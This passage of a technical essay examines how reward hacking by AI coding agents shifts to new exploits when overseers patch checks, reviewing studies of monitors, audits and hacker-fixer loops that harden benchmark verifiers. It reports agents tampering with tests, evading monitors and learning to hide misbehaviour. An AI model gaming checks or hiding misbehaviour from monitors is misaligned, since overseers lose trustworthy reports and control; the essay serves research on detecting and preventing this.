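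For example, suppose that in 1,000 runs the agent uses exploit A 80 times and other exploits 10 times, at most one per run, and the checks miss all of them. The overseer adds a check that stops A, and the agent trains against it.

| Undetected failures in 1,000 runs | Before the new check | After, if the others stay put | After, if the others rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit A | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Other exploits | 10 | 10 | 85 |
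| Gap | 9.0% | 1.0% | 8.5% |

The displacement ratio measures how much of the blocked failure came back in another form:

displacement ratio = rise in other undetected failures / fall in the blocked failure

It is zero if the others stay at 10, and (85 − 10) / 80 = 75/80, or about 0.94, if they rise to 85. A ratio above 1 means that the gap has grown. A negative ratio means that the agent has also given up some failures the new check does not look for. (Criminologists use "displacement" in much the same way, for crime that moves elsewhere when police guard one place.)

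In both cases, the new check flags the same 80 runs in the old logs, and exploit A has not got through since the check was added. The agent's pass rate may also be the same, because the 75 additional failures look like successes.

If an overseer measures the ratio the day after she installs the check, it will probably be near zero, because the agent hasn't trained against the check yet. Like the gap, the ratio doesn't measure how severe the failures are.

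Some displacement can occur without any training. The inequality above assumes that the check does not intervene until the run has finished. A check that blocks an action halfway through changes what the agent reads next, and the agent may then try another approach. *AgentGuard* (2026) describes a set of 15 guardrails for an existing coding agent. Three reviewers classified 300 runs by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without the guardrails. The guardrails prevented an abnormal action in 129 runs and introduced a new one in seven. That is a low rate of new abnormal actions, but the comparison does not show what might happen if the agent were trained against the guardrails.

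### The nearest unblocked strategy

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment site Arbital, argued before today's agents existed that blocking a failure normally shifts it. The article describes an imaginary AI whose goal is human happiness. At first the AI tells jokes and takes out people's rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so its programmers add a large penalty for that. It then turns to cocaine. When they penalise every drug on the prohibited list, it considers inventing a new one. When they forbid it to drug anyone by force, it plans to build a separate machine to do so, then to pay people to do it, and finally to run an advertising campaign for heroin. Between some of these episodes, the AI behaves well enough for the programmers to think they have solved the problem.

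The penalty makes one group of actions less attractive but doesn't change the goal that made them attractive. If a penalized action was the best way to reach the goal, a very similar action would probably work almost as well. So the best remaining option is likely to be just outside the group the programmers penalized, and a more capable AI has more options there.

Arbital gives three preconditions for this argument. First, the AI must choose actions for their consequences, or some other search must be able to find a neighbour of X when X is blocked. Second, the domain must be too rich for anyone to describe all the neighbours. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square works because there are only eight other squares to examine. Third, the programmers must be unable to state exactly what they value. Chess is too complicated for anyone to list the good moves, but a program can recognise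 checkmate exactly, so nobody has to keep patching its definition of winning.

The article draws its evidence from human behavior. When a government outlaws a profitable practice, businesses often move to the closest one that is still technically legal. The article recommends giving an AI a conservative set of approved strategies to choose from, instead of allowing it everything except a list of prohibited ones.

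### Two replies

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed with most of this in the comments but doubted that it described a real danger. He thought a system that maximises some goal minus a list of exceptions looked "totally doomed", so he considered it unlikely that anyone would build one and expected reasonable people to explore workable designs instead. He argued that if a goal can't be explicitly defined, the system must not maximise anything explicitly defined.

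The article's author replied that the disagreement with Christiano might be about whether advanced agents will maximise anything at all over a rich space of options. Christiano favoured agents that choose actions their overseer would approve of. The author expected these agents, too, to turn out to maximise something once somebody worked out the design in detail.

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, questioned whether an AI has to treat each patch as a separate rule. He imagined a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owner forbids it to break white vases, and it breaks a blue one, then a red one. A better robot would work out the purpose of the patches and conclude that it should not break vases. He hoped that a system given enough patches could infer unwritten restrictions. In that case the displacement ratio would be negative, since each new check would also reduce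 failures it doesn't test for.

Armstrong treated this as an open question and worried, among other things, that the system might learn to manipulate people instead. The patches may be consistent with a worse lesson as well as the intended one. If the owner only complains about broken vases he has seen, his complaints fit both "don't break vases" and "don't leave the pieces where he can see them" equally well.

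### How far the arguments fit trained agents

The search precondition can hold even if a language-model agent doesn't weigh consequences. Reinforcement learning does the searching, because attempts that happen to use an exploit similar to a blocked one still earn reward. After training, the agent can no longer adapt in this way, although it may still try another route within a run. Developers also reintroduce some search if they run the agent many times and keep the highest-scoring result.

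The other preconditions depend on the job. A coding agent with a command line has very many options, and its tests cover only part of what the user wants. If an agent can only approve or refuse a refund, its overseer can examine both options. Some mathematical tasks are like chess because a program can verify a formal proof exactly, provided someone has stated the theorem correctly.

Christiano's prediction about what people would build has not held up well for coding agents. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), tests decided whether a submission passed, and a model then gave zero reward to passing submissions it judged to be hacks. This is close to maximising test passes with exceptions, but the judge looked for evidence of hacking in general, so it might also catch exploits similar to known ones. The developers also removed material from which an agent could have recovered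 the reference solution, which left less to exploit whether or not the judge would have detected the exploit.

Armstrong's hope has some support. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model lost reward whenever the researchers detected hacking in its training tasks. On programming problems outside that training, a larger penalty reduced hacking from 38 to 15 percent in one set and from 14 to 3 percent in another. The model had evidently learned something broader than the individual prohibitions, though it still hacked on some problems in both sets.

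However, an instruction that states the purpose may not be enough. In an experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), reinforcement learning taught a model to exploit its grader, and the model then did so 53.6 percent of the time even under instructions that explicitly forbade it. When the training also penalised outputs that the initial model would rarely have produced, exploitation fell to almost zero under all four kinds of instruction tested, and most of the accuracy gains remained. The penalty doesn't rely on a list of exploits, so a new exploit can't avoid it just by being missing from a list.

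### Blocking one exploit, then a hundred

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) observed displacement directly. They trained a coding model on programming problems and rewarded it using incomplete tests with three known weaknesses. They measured whether the programs worked with a complete set of tests that did not affect the reward.

With all three weaknesses open, the model's pass rate rose to 86 percent on the incomplete tests, but on the complete tests it peaked at 49 percent and then fell to 12 percent. When Beigi and colleagues blocked some of the weaknesses, the model switched to exploiting those that still earned reward. Basing the reward on the complete tests suppressed the hacking, but it returned quickly when they switched back to the incomplete tests. An overseer who removes a check because the exploit it was meant to stop has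 disappeared may therefore see that exploit again.

The experiment made shifting easy, because the researchers knew another weakness was available. An overseer who blocks one exploit doesn't know how many are left. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the blocking continues. They built 72 simulated settings in which a model earns reward by planning how to do well under a set of regulations. For 32 of them, they used real rules and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. Whenever the model found a successful loophole, the system added a plain-language patch against it to the rules. A plan that broke any patch earned no reward.

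Liu and colleagues continued five of the settings for 100 rounds. The highest scores mostly came early, but the model kept finding loopholes until the end. Many later plans used the same mechanism as an earlier one, reworded to comply with the patch. They explain that many patches described how an exploit looked but left its mechanism available.

Liu and colleagues also tried making the penalties in the scoring rules up to 20 times as large, which delayed the first loophole but barely changed how many of the historical loopholes the model eventually found. Keeping the model close to its initial behaviour made little difference either, which seems to conflict with *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. The likely reason is that the untrained model could already find loopholes, and staying close to it can only exclude behaviour that was already rare. When Liu and colleagues sampled many plans from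 the untrained model, it found 54 percent of the historical loopholes, compared with 61 percent after training.

Loopholes did not run out in the study's 100 rounds, but the study doesn't give a displacement ratio. The gap can shrink even as the list of loopholes grows if the later ones are rarer or do less harm, and many of the later plans did score lower. The model under training only wrote plans, and another language model simulated the outcomes. Liu and colleagues present the results as evidence of a mechanism, not an estimate of real damage.

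### When the monitor counts its own successes

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen language models, describes a monitor for coding agents in training. The monitor compares each run's commands, network connections, file edits and final patch with a list of suspicious patterns, such as looking up the published fix for the bug. A match reduces the reward. After each stage of training, a reviewing agent reads a sample of runs, prioritizing those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor, and the team adds any recurring new shortcuts to the list.

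On SWE-bench Verified, the hack rate was 51.49 percent without the monitor and 2.13 percent with it. The paper defines the hack rate as the share of runs that trigger the monitor. A run that uses a new shortcut matching none of the monitor's patterns therefore counts as clean, so the drop would look the same whether the agent had stopped cheating or had switched to shortcuts the monitor doesn't detect.

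The team's other figures narrow this down a little. The table shows each figure without the monitor before the arrow and with the monitor after it.

| Benchmark | Passing runs that the monitor flags | Passing runs that it does not flag | All passing runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 41.4% → 0.7% | 36.5% → 65.0% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 23.8% → 0.8% | 50.7% → 66.3% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
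| SWE-bench Pro | 20.6% → 0.1% | 33.4% → 50.3% | 54.0% → 50.4% |

On SWE-bench Verified, flagged passes fell by 40.7 percentage points. The overall pass rate fell by 12.2 points, which is some reassurance, because an agent that had replaced every blocked shortcut with an equally successful one would have lost nothing. The other 28.5 points reappeared as passes that the monitor did not flag. If these are all genuine fixes, the displacement ratio is zero. If they are all unlisted shortcuts, it is 28.5 / 40.7, or 0.70. (This range assumes that the monitored agent makes at least as many genuine fixes as the other one.)

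The true ratio is probably well below 0.70. An agent that can no longer look up the answer has a reason to learn to fix bugs, and the reviewing agent searches for new shortcuts between stages. But Rajan's audit found that this benchmark's tests accept some wrong patches, so a patch that passes without triggering the monitor may still be wrong. Training against a monitor also gives the agent a reason to avoid detection. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by OpenAI researchers that penalising a model when a monitor detects misbehaviour in its reasoning can teach the model to hide the misbehaviour rather than stop.

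The Qwen team argue that no fixed reward can stay effective as agents improve, and that developers have to keep rebuilding the checks alongside the agent. Their data give this some support. After they had closed several known leaks in the training tasks, most of the suspicious behaviours they counted had a lower pass rate than average. Runs that retrieved material containing the solution were the clearest exception, passing 72 percent of the time against 60 percent overall. They were only about 4 percent of all runs, but training that rewards passing would tend to make them more common.

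Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, also used a growing list of penalties, but judged the results by a measure outside the list. Their reward came from a model trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. When they trained on this reward alone, about 60 percent of a counselling model's replies began with "Okay", and nearly all of a story-writing model's stories contained the word "galactic". In their method, another language model reads a sample of responses every five training steps and can write one new penalty for a habit that the reward seems to encourage.

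They then scored both models on benchmarks not used in training. With reward alone, the counselling model peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. With the penalties, it peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. The story-writing model ended at 54.8 without penalties and 60.5 with them. If new bad habits had fully replaced the penalised ones, these scores should not have improved, so much of the penalties' effect was probably to remove failures. Some failures may also have moved, since both penalised models ended slightly below their peaks. A benchmark for average quality could also miss a rare but serious failure, which would matter more to the overseer than a repeated word.

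### What a training record cannot reveal

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that even a closer study of the training logs, on its own, is not guaranteed to separate genuine fixes from unlisted shortcuts in a result like the Qwen team's 28.5 points. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards that come from a verifier.

They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer but may also accept wrong ones. It follows that

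share accepted = share correct + share accepted but wrong

When the verifier is the only check, the last term is the gap. Training raises the total on the left, and the reward does not distinguish between the two terms on the right.

The proof compares two possible worlds with the same model, tasks, verifier and random choices. Every accepted answer is correct in one world, but some are wrong in the other. At the first training step, the model receives the same task in both worlds and gives the same answer. The verifier returns the same verdict, so training changes the model in the same way. Every later step therefore also starts from identical models, and the two worlds produce identical records.

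Three limits follow from this:

- **Detection.** A monitor that reads only the record must raise the alarm in both worlds or in neither. It detects wrong answers exactly as often as it raises false alarms.
- **Identification.** Even if somebody tells the monitor that some accepted answers are wrong, it cannot guarantee to say which. For any accepted answer, there is a possible world that fits the record and in which the monitor mislabels that answer at least half the time.
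- **Control.** No correction to training that relies only on the record can guarantee to make wrong accepted answers rarer without also making correct ones rarer. If the correct and wrong answers changed places, the record would be the same, but the correction would now suppress the correct ones.

Better logging doesn't help, because the record in the proof already includes every task, answer and verdict, along with the model's parameters. More training data from the same verifier doesn't help either.

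The argument of Moya and colleagues applies even when the overseer keeps adding checks, although they assume that the verifier stays the same throughout training. Her enlarged set of checks is a stricter verifier, and the same argument applies to whatever passes it. It also applies if her checks sometimes reject good work. These rejections break the assumption that every correct answer is accepted, but they only add to the possible worlds that fit the record.

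The theorem's most important assumption is that the monitor has no information about correctness beyond the verifier's verdicts. A reviewer who reads that an agent deleted a failing test, and understands what tests are for, can rule out that the deletion was a proper fix. Moya and colleagues say that the theorem may not apply to a monitor with such knowledge of the task. A monitor's ability to find wrong answers therefore has to come from knowledge of the task, because a larger log can't supply it. The theorem doesn't show that the Qwen team's monitor is useless, or that every monitor fails on every task.

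The other option is an audit, in which someone determines whether each answer in a sample of accepted answers is correct. Moya and colleagues use the results to correct the training. Their method makes the wrong answers found in audits less likely while keeping the overall acceptance rate rising as fast as before. Since accepted answers are either correct or wrong, any reduction in wrong ones then produces an equal gain in correct ones.

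They tested this on a small language model that had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the correct last two digits and a wrong beginning. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of answers, but only 2.2 percent of answers were correct. Training with audits of every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2 percent, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2 percent. Auditing was easy here because a program can compute the right answer immediately and without error, while an audit of an agent's work may take an expert hours and still be wrong.

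The overseer could nevertheless learn a lot about the check that stopped exploit A from a small audit. If she examined 100 of the 1,000 later runs at random, she would expect to find one bad run if the other exploits had stayed at 10, and eight or nine if they had risen to 85. She would find three or fewer about 98 percent of the time in the first case and less than 3 percent of the time in the second. The sample has to include runs that no check flagged, since all the displaced failures are among them. Similarly, Moya and colleagues' estimates from partial audits hold only if every accepted answer has some chance of being selected.

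## Attacking the checks again after each repair

An audit can show the overseer that failures have moved, but only after the agent has trained against the repaired check. She can find out earlier by having another model attack the check as soon as she repairs it. If the attacker gets past it in a different way as easily as it did before the repair, the repair will probably move the failures instead of preventing them.

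Researchers have tried this mainly on benchmarks for coding agents. In KernelBench, the agent must write a GPU program that does a given calculation faster than a reference version. In Terminal Bench, the agent gets a command line and a job, such as repairing a script or configuring a server. In both, a verifier gives the reward, and the attacker is a language model told to earn it without doing the task. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of tasks, in which the attacker uses an exploit to pass the verifier.

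### Attack, patch, validate

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) automates the procedure with three language-model agents. A hacker has up to three attempts per round to earn full reward without solving the task, and it can read why its previous attempts in that round failed. When an attempt succeeds, a fixer studies it and edits the verifier to block the exploit. A solver then attempts the task honestly under the edited verifier. If the solver passes, the loop keeps the edit and the hacker attacks the new version. If the solver fails, the loop discards the edit and the fixer tries again with a record of what broke. The loop ends after ten rounds of attack, or earlier if the hacker fails all three attempts in a round.

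The hacker could read the verifier's source code for most of the run. The fixers shared their repairs, so a patch written for one task could protect others with the same weakness. A small model, Gemini 3 Flash, played both hacker and fixer. Zhong and colleagues then tested the repaired verifiers by having the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro attack them without seeing their code.

In some attacks, Gemini 3.1 Pro received hints describing already published exploits, 15 for KernelBench and 8 for Terminal Bench. In others, it was told only to cheat and had to work out how.

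| Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate | KernelBench, before → after | Terminal Bench, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Known exploits | 62% → 0% | 50% → 39% |
| Unprompted search | 76% → 0% | 39% → 17% |
| Legitimate solutions | 98% → 98% | 76% → 65% |

KernelBench was easier to repair than Terminal Bench because its tasks all use the same verifier, while each Terminal Bench task has its own tests. Zhong and colleagues measured the KernelBench results on one task, whose final verifier contained code that fixers had written for 13 other tasks. Terminal Bench's tests also ran in the same container (an isolated software environment) as the agent, so an attacker could tamper with the programs the tests relied on. All eight published exploits did this.

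The zero success rates for KernelBench come from attackers that never responded to a repair. Zhong and colleagues collected the attack programs once and ran them against every version of the verifier, reasoning that an attacker who can't see the verifier would write the same programs anyway. Reusing the programs makes the comparison fair, but the loop's own hacker did respond to repairs. It was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 rounds (including rounds that only shared repairs), even though the measured success rates had been at zero since round 8.

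On Terminal Bench, one variant of the loop, in which the hacker could not read the verifier, made some exploits easier. Its repairs cut confirmed successes in the unprompted search from 36 to 17 percent, but successes with known, published exploits rose from 43 to 51 percent. Zhong and colleagues explain that this hacker never tried that kind of exploit, so nobody repaired the weakness, while the patches added machinery that such exploits could use. An overseer who measured only the unprompted search would have seen successes fall by about half and missed the rise in successes with known exploits.

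### Legitimate solutions must still pass

The KernelBench run accidentally came close to stopping attacks by rejecting every submission. Its final verifier accepted none of the legitimate programs in the evaluation. To save time, Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution, which never used a standard function for submitting custom code. When a patch blocked that function, the reference solution still passed, so the loop kept the patch.

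Zhong and colleagues then had the fixer relax two faulty defences. At the final round, this raised the acceptance of legitimate programs to 98 percent, and the attacks still failed. At round 5, however, most of the apparent protection had come from rejecting nearly everything. The same correction there raised the acceptance of legitimate programs from zero to 98 percent, but it also raised the acceptance of known-exploit attacks from 5 to 41 percent.

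The Terminal Bench results look weaker for the same reason. Legitimate solves fell from 76.1 to 65.2 percent, a loss of one in seven. If the patched verifiers had failed one submission in seven at random, success with known exploits would have fallen from 50 to 43 percent. It fell to 39, so the loop did only a little better than random rejection against known exploits. Success in the unprompted search fell by more than half, which random rejection can't explain.

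The 50 and 39 percent figures also include attackers who passed by doing the task properly. After Zhong and colleagues used a judge model to exclude those attackers, the fall in known-exploit success was 6.5 percentage points instead of 11.

### Moving the grader out of reach

In October, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), a team that included several of the same researchers, published a revised loop in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. The loop first separates the verifier from the agent. When the agent has finished, the system copies only the output files named on a list into a fresh container and runs the verifier there, so changes the agent made elsewhere on its own machine don't reach the verifier. Software drafts the list by running a reference solution and recording which files it changes. This first version is deliberately generous, and the fixer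 can shorten it later.

The hacker can read the verifier's code and the list of files throughout. A patch has to pass three gates before the loop accepts it:

1. A reviewing model rejects the patch if it weakens or hides a check, or changes what counts as finishing the task.
2. The system replays stored legitimate solutions, and all of them have to pass.
3. A new solver, which has seen neither the reference solution nor the verifier, has to complete the task.

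In a task to build an image classifier, a patch passed all 11 replays. But the new solver organised its program differently from the stored solutions and needed a file that the patch had removed from the list. The loop rejected the patch, and the fixer put the file back while keeping the added checks.

The hacker and fixer for Terminal Bench both ran on GPT-5.6-Luna, one of OpenAI's weaker models, for up to 15 rounds. Recorded model costs averaged $1.45 per task. Zeng and colleagues then tested the repaired verifiers with GPT-5.6-Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are all stronger models. Under each condition, every model attempted 102 tasks three times each. An attack counted as successful only if it earned the reward and GPT-5.6-Sol judged it to be an exploit.

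### Three kinds of attack

Zeng and colleagues tested known exploits, an unprompted search, and a verifier-aware attacker, which can read the source code of the check it is trying to pass. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded on Terminal Bench.

| Model and version of the verifiers | Known exploits | Unprompted search | Verifier-aware | Legitimate solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, original | 88.2% | 43.5% | 82.4% | 90.5% |
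| GPT-5.6-Sol, separated | 3.9% | 19.9% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, after the full loop | 2.3% | 7.8% | 49.3% | 92.5% |
| Opus 5, original | 95.4% | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Opus 5, separated | 18.3% | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Opus 5, after the full loop | 5.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, original | 23.2% | 23.2% | 83.3% | 80.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, separated | 3.3% | 19.9% | 78.4% | 81.4% |
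| Gemini 3.1 Pro, after the full loop | 1.0% | 8.2% | 40.2% | 79.1% |

A drop in known exploits doesn't show whether a repair closed the gap or shifted it, because the old routes stop working in both cases. For GPT-5.6-Sol, separation alone cut known exploits from 88.2 to 3.9 percent, but verifier-aware success rose from 82.4 to 89.9 percent. An overseer who saw only the first result might consider the repair complete.

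The rise may not mean much, because verifier-aware success fell slightly for the other two models. The average across all three was 88 percent both before and after separation. Separation therefore did almost nothing against an attacker that knew how the verifier worked. It stops the agent from tampering with the grader, but the grader still has to read the agent's output, and an attacker that knows a check is shallow can produce output that satisfies it.

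A list of known exploits can also go out of date. After separation, every model did worse with the hints than without them. GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded in 3.9 percent of attempts with hints and 19.9 percent without, probably because the hints directed it to routes that no longer existed. A low success rate with known exploits is therefore a poor guide to how often the same model would succeed by searching on its own.

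The unprompted search can reveal some shifting to other routes, but only if the attacker happens to think of the new route within three attempts. The search's results fell at both stages for all three models.

On the hardest test, the verifier-aware column, attack success fell by 33 to 43 percentage points between the original and final verifiers, depending on the model, while the rate of legitimate solves changed by no more than about two points. If new exploits had been just as easy to find after every repair, the verifier-aware rate would not have fallen, so the full loop did more than replace one exploit with another. For Opus 5, however, the rate was still 63.1 percent, twelve times its rate with known exploits.

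The successes behind that 63.1 percent were spread very unevenly across tasks. Opus 5 succeeded at least once on 73 of the 102 tasks, and in about 88 percent of its attempts on those. It failed all three times on the other 29. If every task had been equally vulnerable, it would have succeeded at least once on about 97 of them. The loop seems to have secured some tasks fairly well and left most of the others highly vulnerable to an attacker with the source code.

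The contrast was even greater on KernelBench. After the loop had repaired 53 tasks, Opus 5 failed in every attempt with known exploits and in every unprompted search, but it succeeded 81.1 percent of the time when it had the verifier's source code. The zero success rates that Zhong and colleagues reported in June are compatible with a result like this, because their attackers could not read the verifier.

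### What an attack rate says about the gap

An attacker under orders to cheat tries to cheat every time, and an ordinary agent doesn't. For exploits, the overseer's gap is roughly

gap = share of runs in which the agent tries an exploit × share of those attempts that succeed

If her agent's exploit attempts succeed as often as those of the verifier-aware Opus 5, the gap is about 1.3 percent when it tries an exploit in 2 percent of its runs, and about 25 percent when it tries in 40 percent. The attack rate measures only how often attempts succeed, so it can show that an exploit is still available, but not how often the agent will look for one.

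It is also unclear which column best represents an agent in training. The agent usually can't read the verifier, which makes it more like the unprompted attacker. But it may have thousands of attempts, so the unprompted attacker's three attempts probably understate what the agent would find. The verifier-aware attacker has information the agent usually lacks, but it also had only three attempts, so its success rate isn't a reliable upper limit.

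Zeng and colleagues tested fixed models and left training an agent against the repaired verifiers for future work, so their results don't give a displacement ratio.

### One repair or fifteen rounds

An overseer could save effort by collecting many exploits and then repairing them all at once. Zeng and colleagues compared this one-off repair with their loop. A hacker attacked the separated verifiers up to 45 times on each task, stopping once 15 attacks had succeeded, and the fixer then wrote a single repair. Opus 5 attacked the resulting verifiers.

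| Repair | Known exploits | Unprompted search | Verifier-aware | Legitimate solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation only | 18.3% | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| One-off, with the gates | 15.4% | 24.5% | 83.3% | 93.8% |
| One-off, without the gates | 8.8% | 18.6% | 72.5% | 83.0% |
| Up to 15 rounds, with the gates | 5.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| Up to 15 rounds, without the gates | 4.9% | 7.5% | 57.5% | 71.2% |

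With the gates, the loop reduced verifier-aware success to 63.1 percent and the one-off repair to 83.3 percent, with similar rates of legitimate solves. Without the gates, both methods allowed fewer successful attacks but rejected many more legitimate solutions. An overseer who chose by attack success rate alone would pick the last row and lose a fifth of the legitimate solves.

The loop has an advantage because some weaknesses appear only after a repair. In one task, the agent had to correct an error in an astronomy library. The first repair added tests that the agent could not replace. The hacker then disabled a comparison tool those tests used. When the fixer wrote a new tool, the hacker overwrote it too, so the fixer built the comparison into the tests themselves. The one-off repair added similar tests but kept the vulnerable tool, because no attacker had yet had a reason to attack it.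 Verifier-aware attacks by Opus 5 later succeeded in all three attempts against the one-off version and in none against the loop's version.

Effort may explain part of the difference, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge. On the 105 tasks they started with, the loop cost about $153 and the one-off repair about $25. But effort is unlikely to explain all of it. After two rounds and at most six attack attempts, the loop had already reduced verifier-aware success to 76.8 percent, with legitimate solves at 92.8 percent.

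What the hacker can see during the loop also affects how well the repairs work. When Zeng and colleagues withheld the verifier's source code from the hacker, Opus 5's verifier-aware success rate after 15 rounds was still 91.2 percent. Its success rate in the unprompted search was 25.8 percent, about twice the rate for the full loop. Giving the hacker the source code therefore led to repairs that also protected against attackers who didn't have it.

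### Three failed attempts

Opus 5's unprompted search broke 295 of the 310 original verifiers at least once across Terminal Bench, KernelBench and SETA (a collection of automatically generated command-line tasks). After the repair loop, all three of its attempts failed on 201 of those 295 tasks, or 68 percent.

Three failed attacks on a single task are weak evidence that the repair works. An exploit that succeeds one time in five would still fail three times in a row about half the time. The 3/n shortcut is too rough for so few attempts, and the exact calculation rules out only success rates above 63 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

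The overseer can't get a tighter limit by pooling the 603 failed attempts on those 201 tasks, because the tasks were selected for having only failed attempts. The tasks where Opus 5 still succeeded at least once are more informative. It succeeded in about 70 percent of its attempts on them, on both Terminal Bench and SETA. If most tasks had kept a moderate weakness, many would have had one success in three attempts, and the average would have been lower. So a good number of the 201 tasks are probably hard for this attacker to exploit.

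A small weakness could still matter in training. If an exploit works in 1 percent of attempts, there is a 97 percent chance that three attempts will all fail. But in 1,000 training attempts, it would work about ten times and earn reward each time.

The 68 percent also combines very different results. Opus 5 failed in all three attempts on all 53 KernelBench tasks, 84 of the 102 Terminal Bench tasks and 77 of the 155 SETA tasks, or 69 percent of the 310 tasks overall. When it could read the verifier, it failed in all three attempts on only 56 tasks, or 18 percent.

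### Thirteen exploitable tasks or forty-seven

The June and October papers both report 3,632 successful exploit runs, but they differ on how many of the 89 tasks in Terminal Bench 2.0 were initially exploitable. The June paper counts 13 (15 percent), and the October paper counts 47 (53 percent).

The runs appeared in April in *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), a dataset by an overlapping team. The team used three models, without access to the verifiers' source code, to make more than 40,000 attack attempts on tasks from five benchmarks. They found at least one exploit for 395 tasks, attacked those tasks again, and confirmed 331 of them.

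| Publication | Exploitable tasks | Tasks examined | Exploitable in Terminal Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Terminal Wrench*, April | 331 | 1,860 | 14 of 89 |
| Zhong and colleagues, June | 323 | 1,968 | 13 of 89 |
| Zeng and colleagues, October | 409 | 1,860 | 47 of 89 |

The totals of 1,860 and 1,968 differ because some benchmarks share tasks, and the larger total counts 108 of them twice. The double counting doesn't account for the 47. None of the three papers explains that number, although their other figures rule out some explanations.

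The June and October papers both list 238 exploitable tasks from SETA, so all 86 additional tasks in October come from the Terminal Bench family, where the count rose from 85 to 171. Counting shared tasks twice can't explain the increase, since the April dataset lists only 107 exploitable tasks in that family even with duplicates. A looser definition of an exploit doesn't seem to be enough to explain it either. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), which uses the same dataset, notes that its exploit runs already include "non-serious" hacks. October's total of 409 is also higher than the 395 tasks for which Bercovich and colleagues had found any exploit before confirming the results.

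The October count must therefore either include runs outside the April dataset or be wrong. Until someone publishes the list of 47 tasks, 13 or 14 is the better-supported figure. According to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), version 2.1 of the benchmark revised 28 of the 89 tasks after a community review, so neither count describes the current version.

The 102 tasks in the October experiments don't give a better estimate of how common exploitable tasks are, because Zeng and colleagues selected tasks that GPT-5.6-Luna could both solve and exploit. This selection suits a test of repairs but overstates the share of vulnerable tasks in the whole benchmark.

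### Limits set by the attacker

The loop labels a task "robust" when its hacker stops finding exploits, but Zeng and colleagues say that the label is not a security guarantee. In one KernelBench task, the loop accepted five repairs and stopped after the hacker failed three times. Opus 5 then found another exploit, which moved most of the work to a place the timer didn't measure.

Zhong and colleagues argue that this matters less when the hacker and the agent come from the same generation of models, because they tend to find the same exploits. The same overlap that makes capture–recapture estimates too low would be useful here. An overseer could use a copy of her agent as the hacker and replace it with a newer copy as training goes on, but she would have no protection against exploits that only a later or stronger model would find.

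She could also tell the attacker about earlier failures at the start. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes BenchJack, an auditing agent that examines benchmarks using a checklist of flaws from past incidents, and proposes alternating its audits with repairs. Starting from a checklist should catch common mistakes quickly. The October results are a reason to also let the attacker search beyond it, since fixed hints became a handicap once the verifiers changed.

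### Limits set by the judge

GPT-5.6-Sol judged which successful attacks, including its own, were exploits. If it mistakes an exploit for a legitimate solution, the measured attack rate is too low. In the earlier audit of exploitable tasks, the researchers checked by hand the first 49 environments with a confirmed exploit and found no false positives. That check used a different judging prompt and couldn't reveal exploits that the judge had missed.

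Attackers in these experiments may also be easier to detect than an agent that cheats without being told to, because they have permission to cheat and many say openly what they are doing. Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score exploit runs for suspicion, using a threshold that would flag 5 percent of legitimate runs. GPT-5.4 caught 82 percent of the exploits when it could read the attacker's reasoning and 44 percent when it could see only the actions and their results.

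Zeng and colleagues calculated the legitimate solve rates without a judge, counting every run that earned the reward after an instruction to do the task properly. If some of those runs cheated anyway, blocking their exploits would lower the solve rate without affecting any honest solution.

### Limits set by the task

Every task in these experiments has a stated goal and at least one known solution, so the fixer can compare an exploit with proper work, and the gates can check that proper work still passes. Some verifiers still can't be repaired. In one example from Zhong and colleagues, the agent must erase a file so that nobody can recover it. From inside the container, secure erasure looks the same as ordinary deletion, so no patch to the tests can distinguish them.

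Most of what the overseer's agent does is less clearly defined. She could run the loop for a specific rule, such as requiring approval for large transfers. The attacker would try to make a large transfer without approval, and records of proper transfers would serve as the legitimate solutions. For "do nothing harmful with customer data", she has no reference solution, and an attacker's success depends on someone recognising the harm. Stored sessions are also hard to replay if they involved other people or outside services. She can still attack her checks after every repair, but she learns less from a failed attack, because the attacker and the judge may both overlook the same kind of harm.

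## Reading the record of failures over successive rounds

An overseer who can't stage a useful attack still learns of failures from ordinary use. Each time someone notices one, she adds a check against it. After a year she has a dated list of failures and repairs, and she wants to know whether the repairs are leaving fewer ways for her agent to fail.

### Ten kinds of failure or ten thousand

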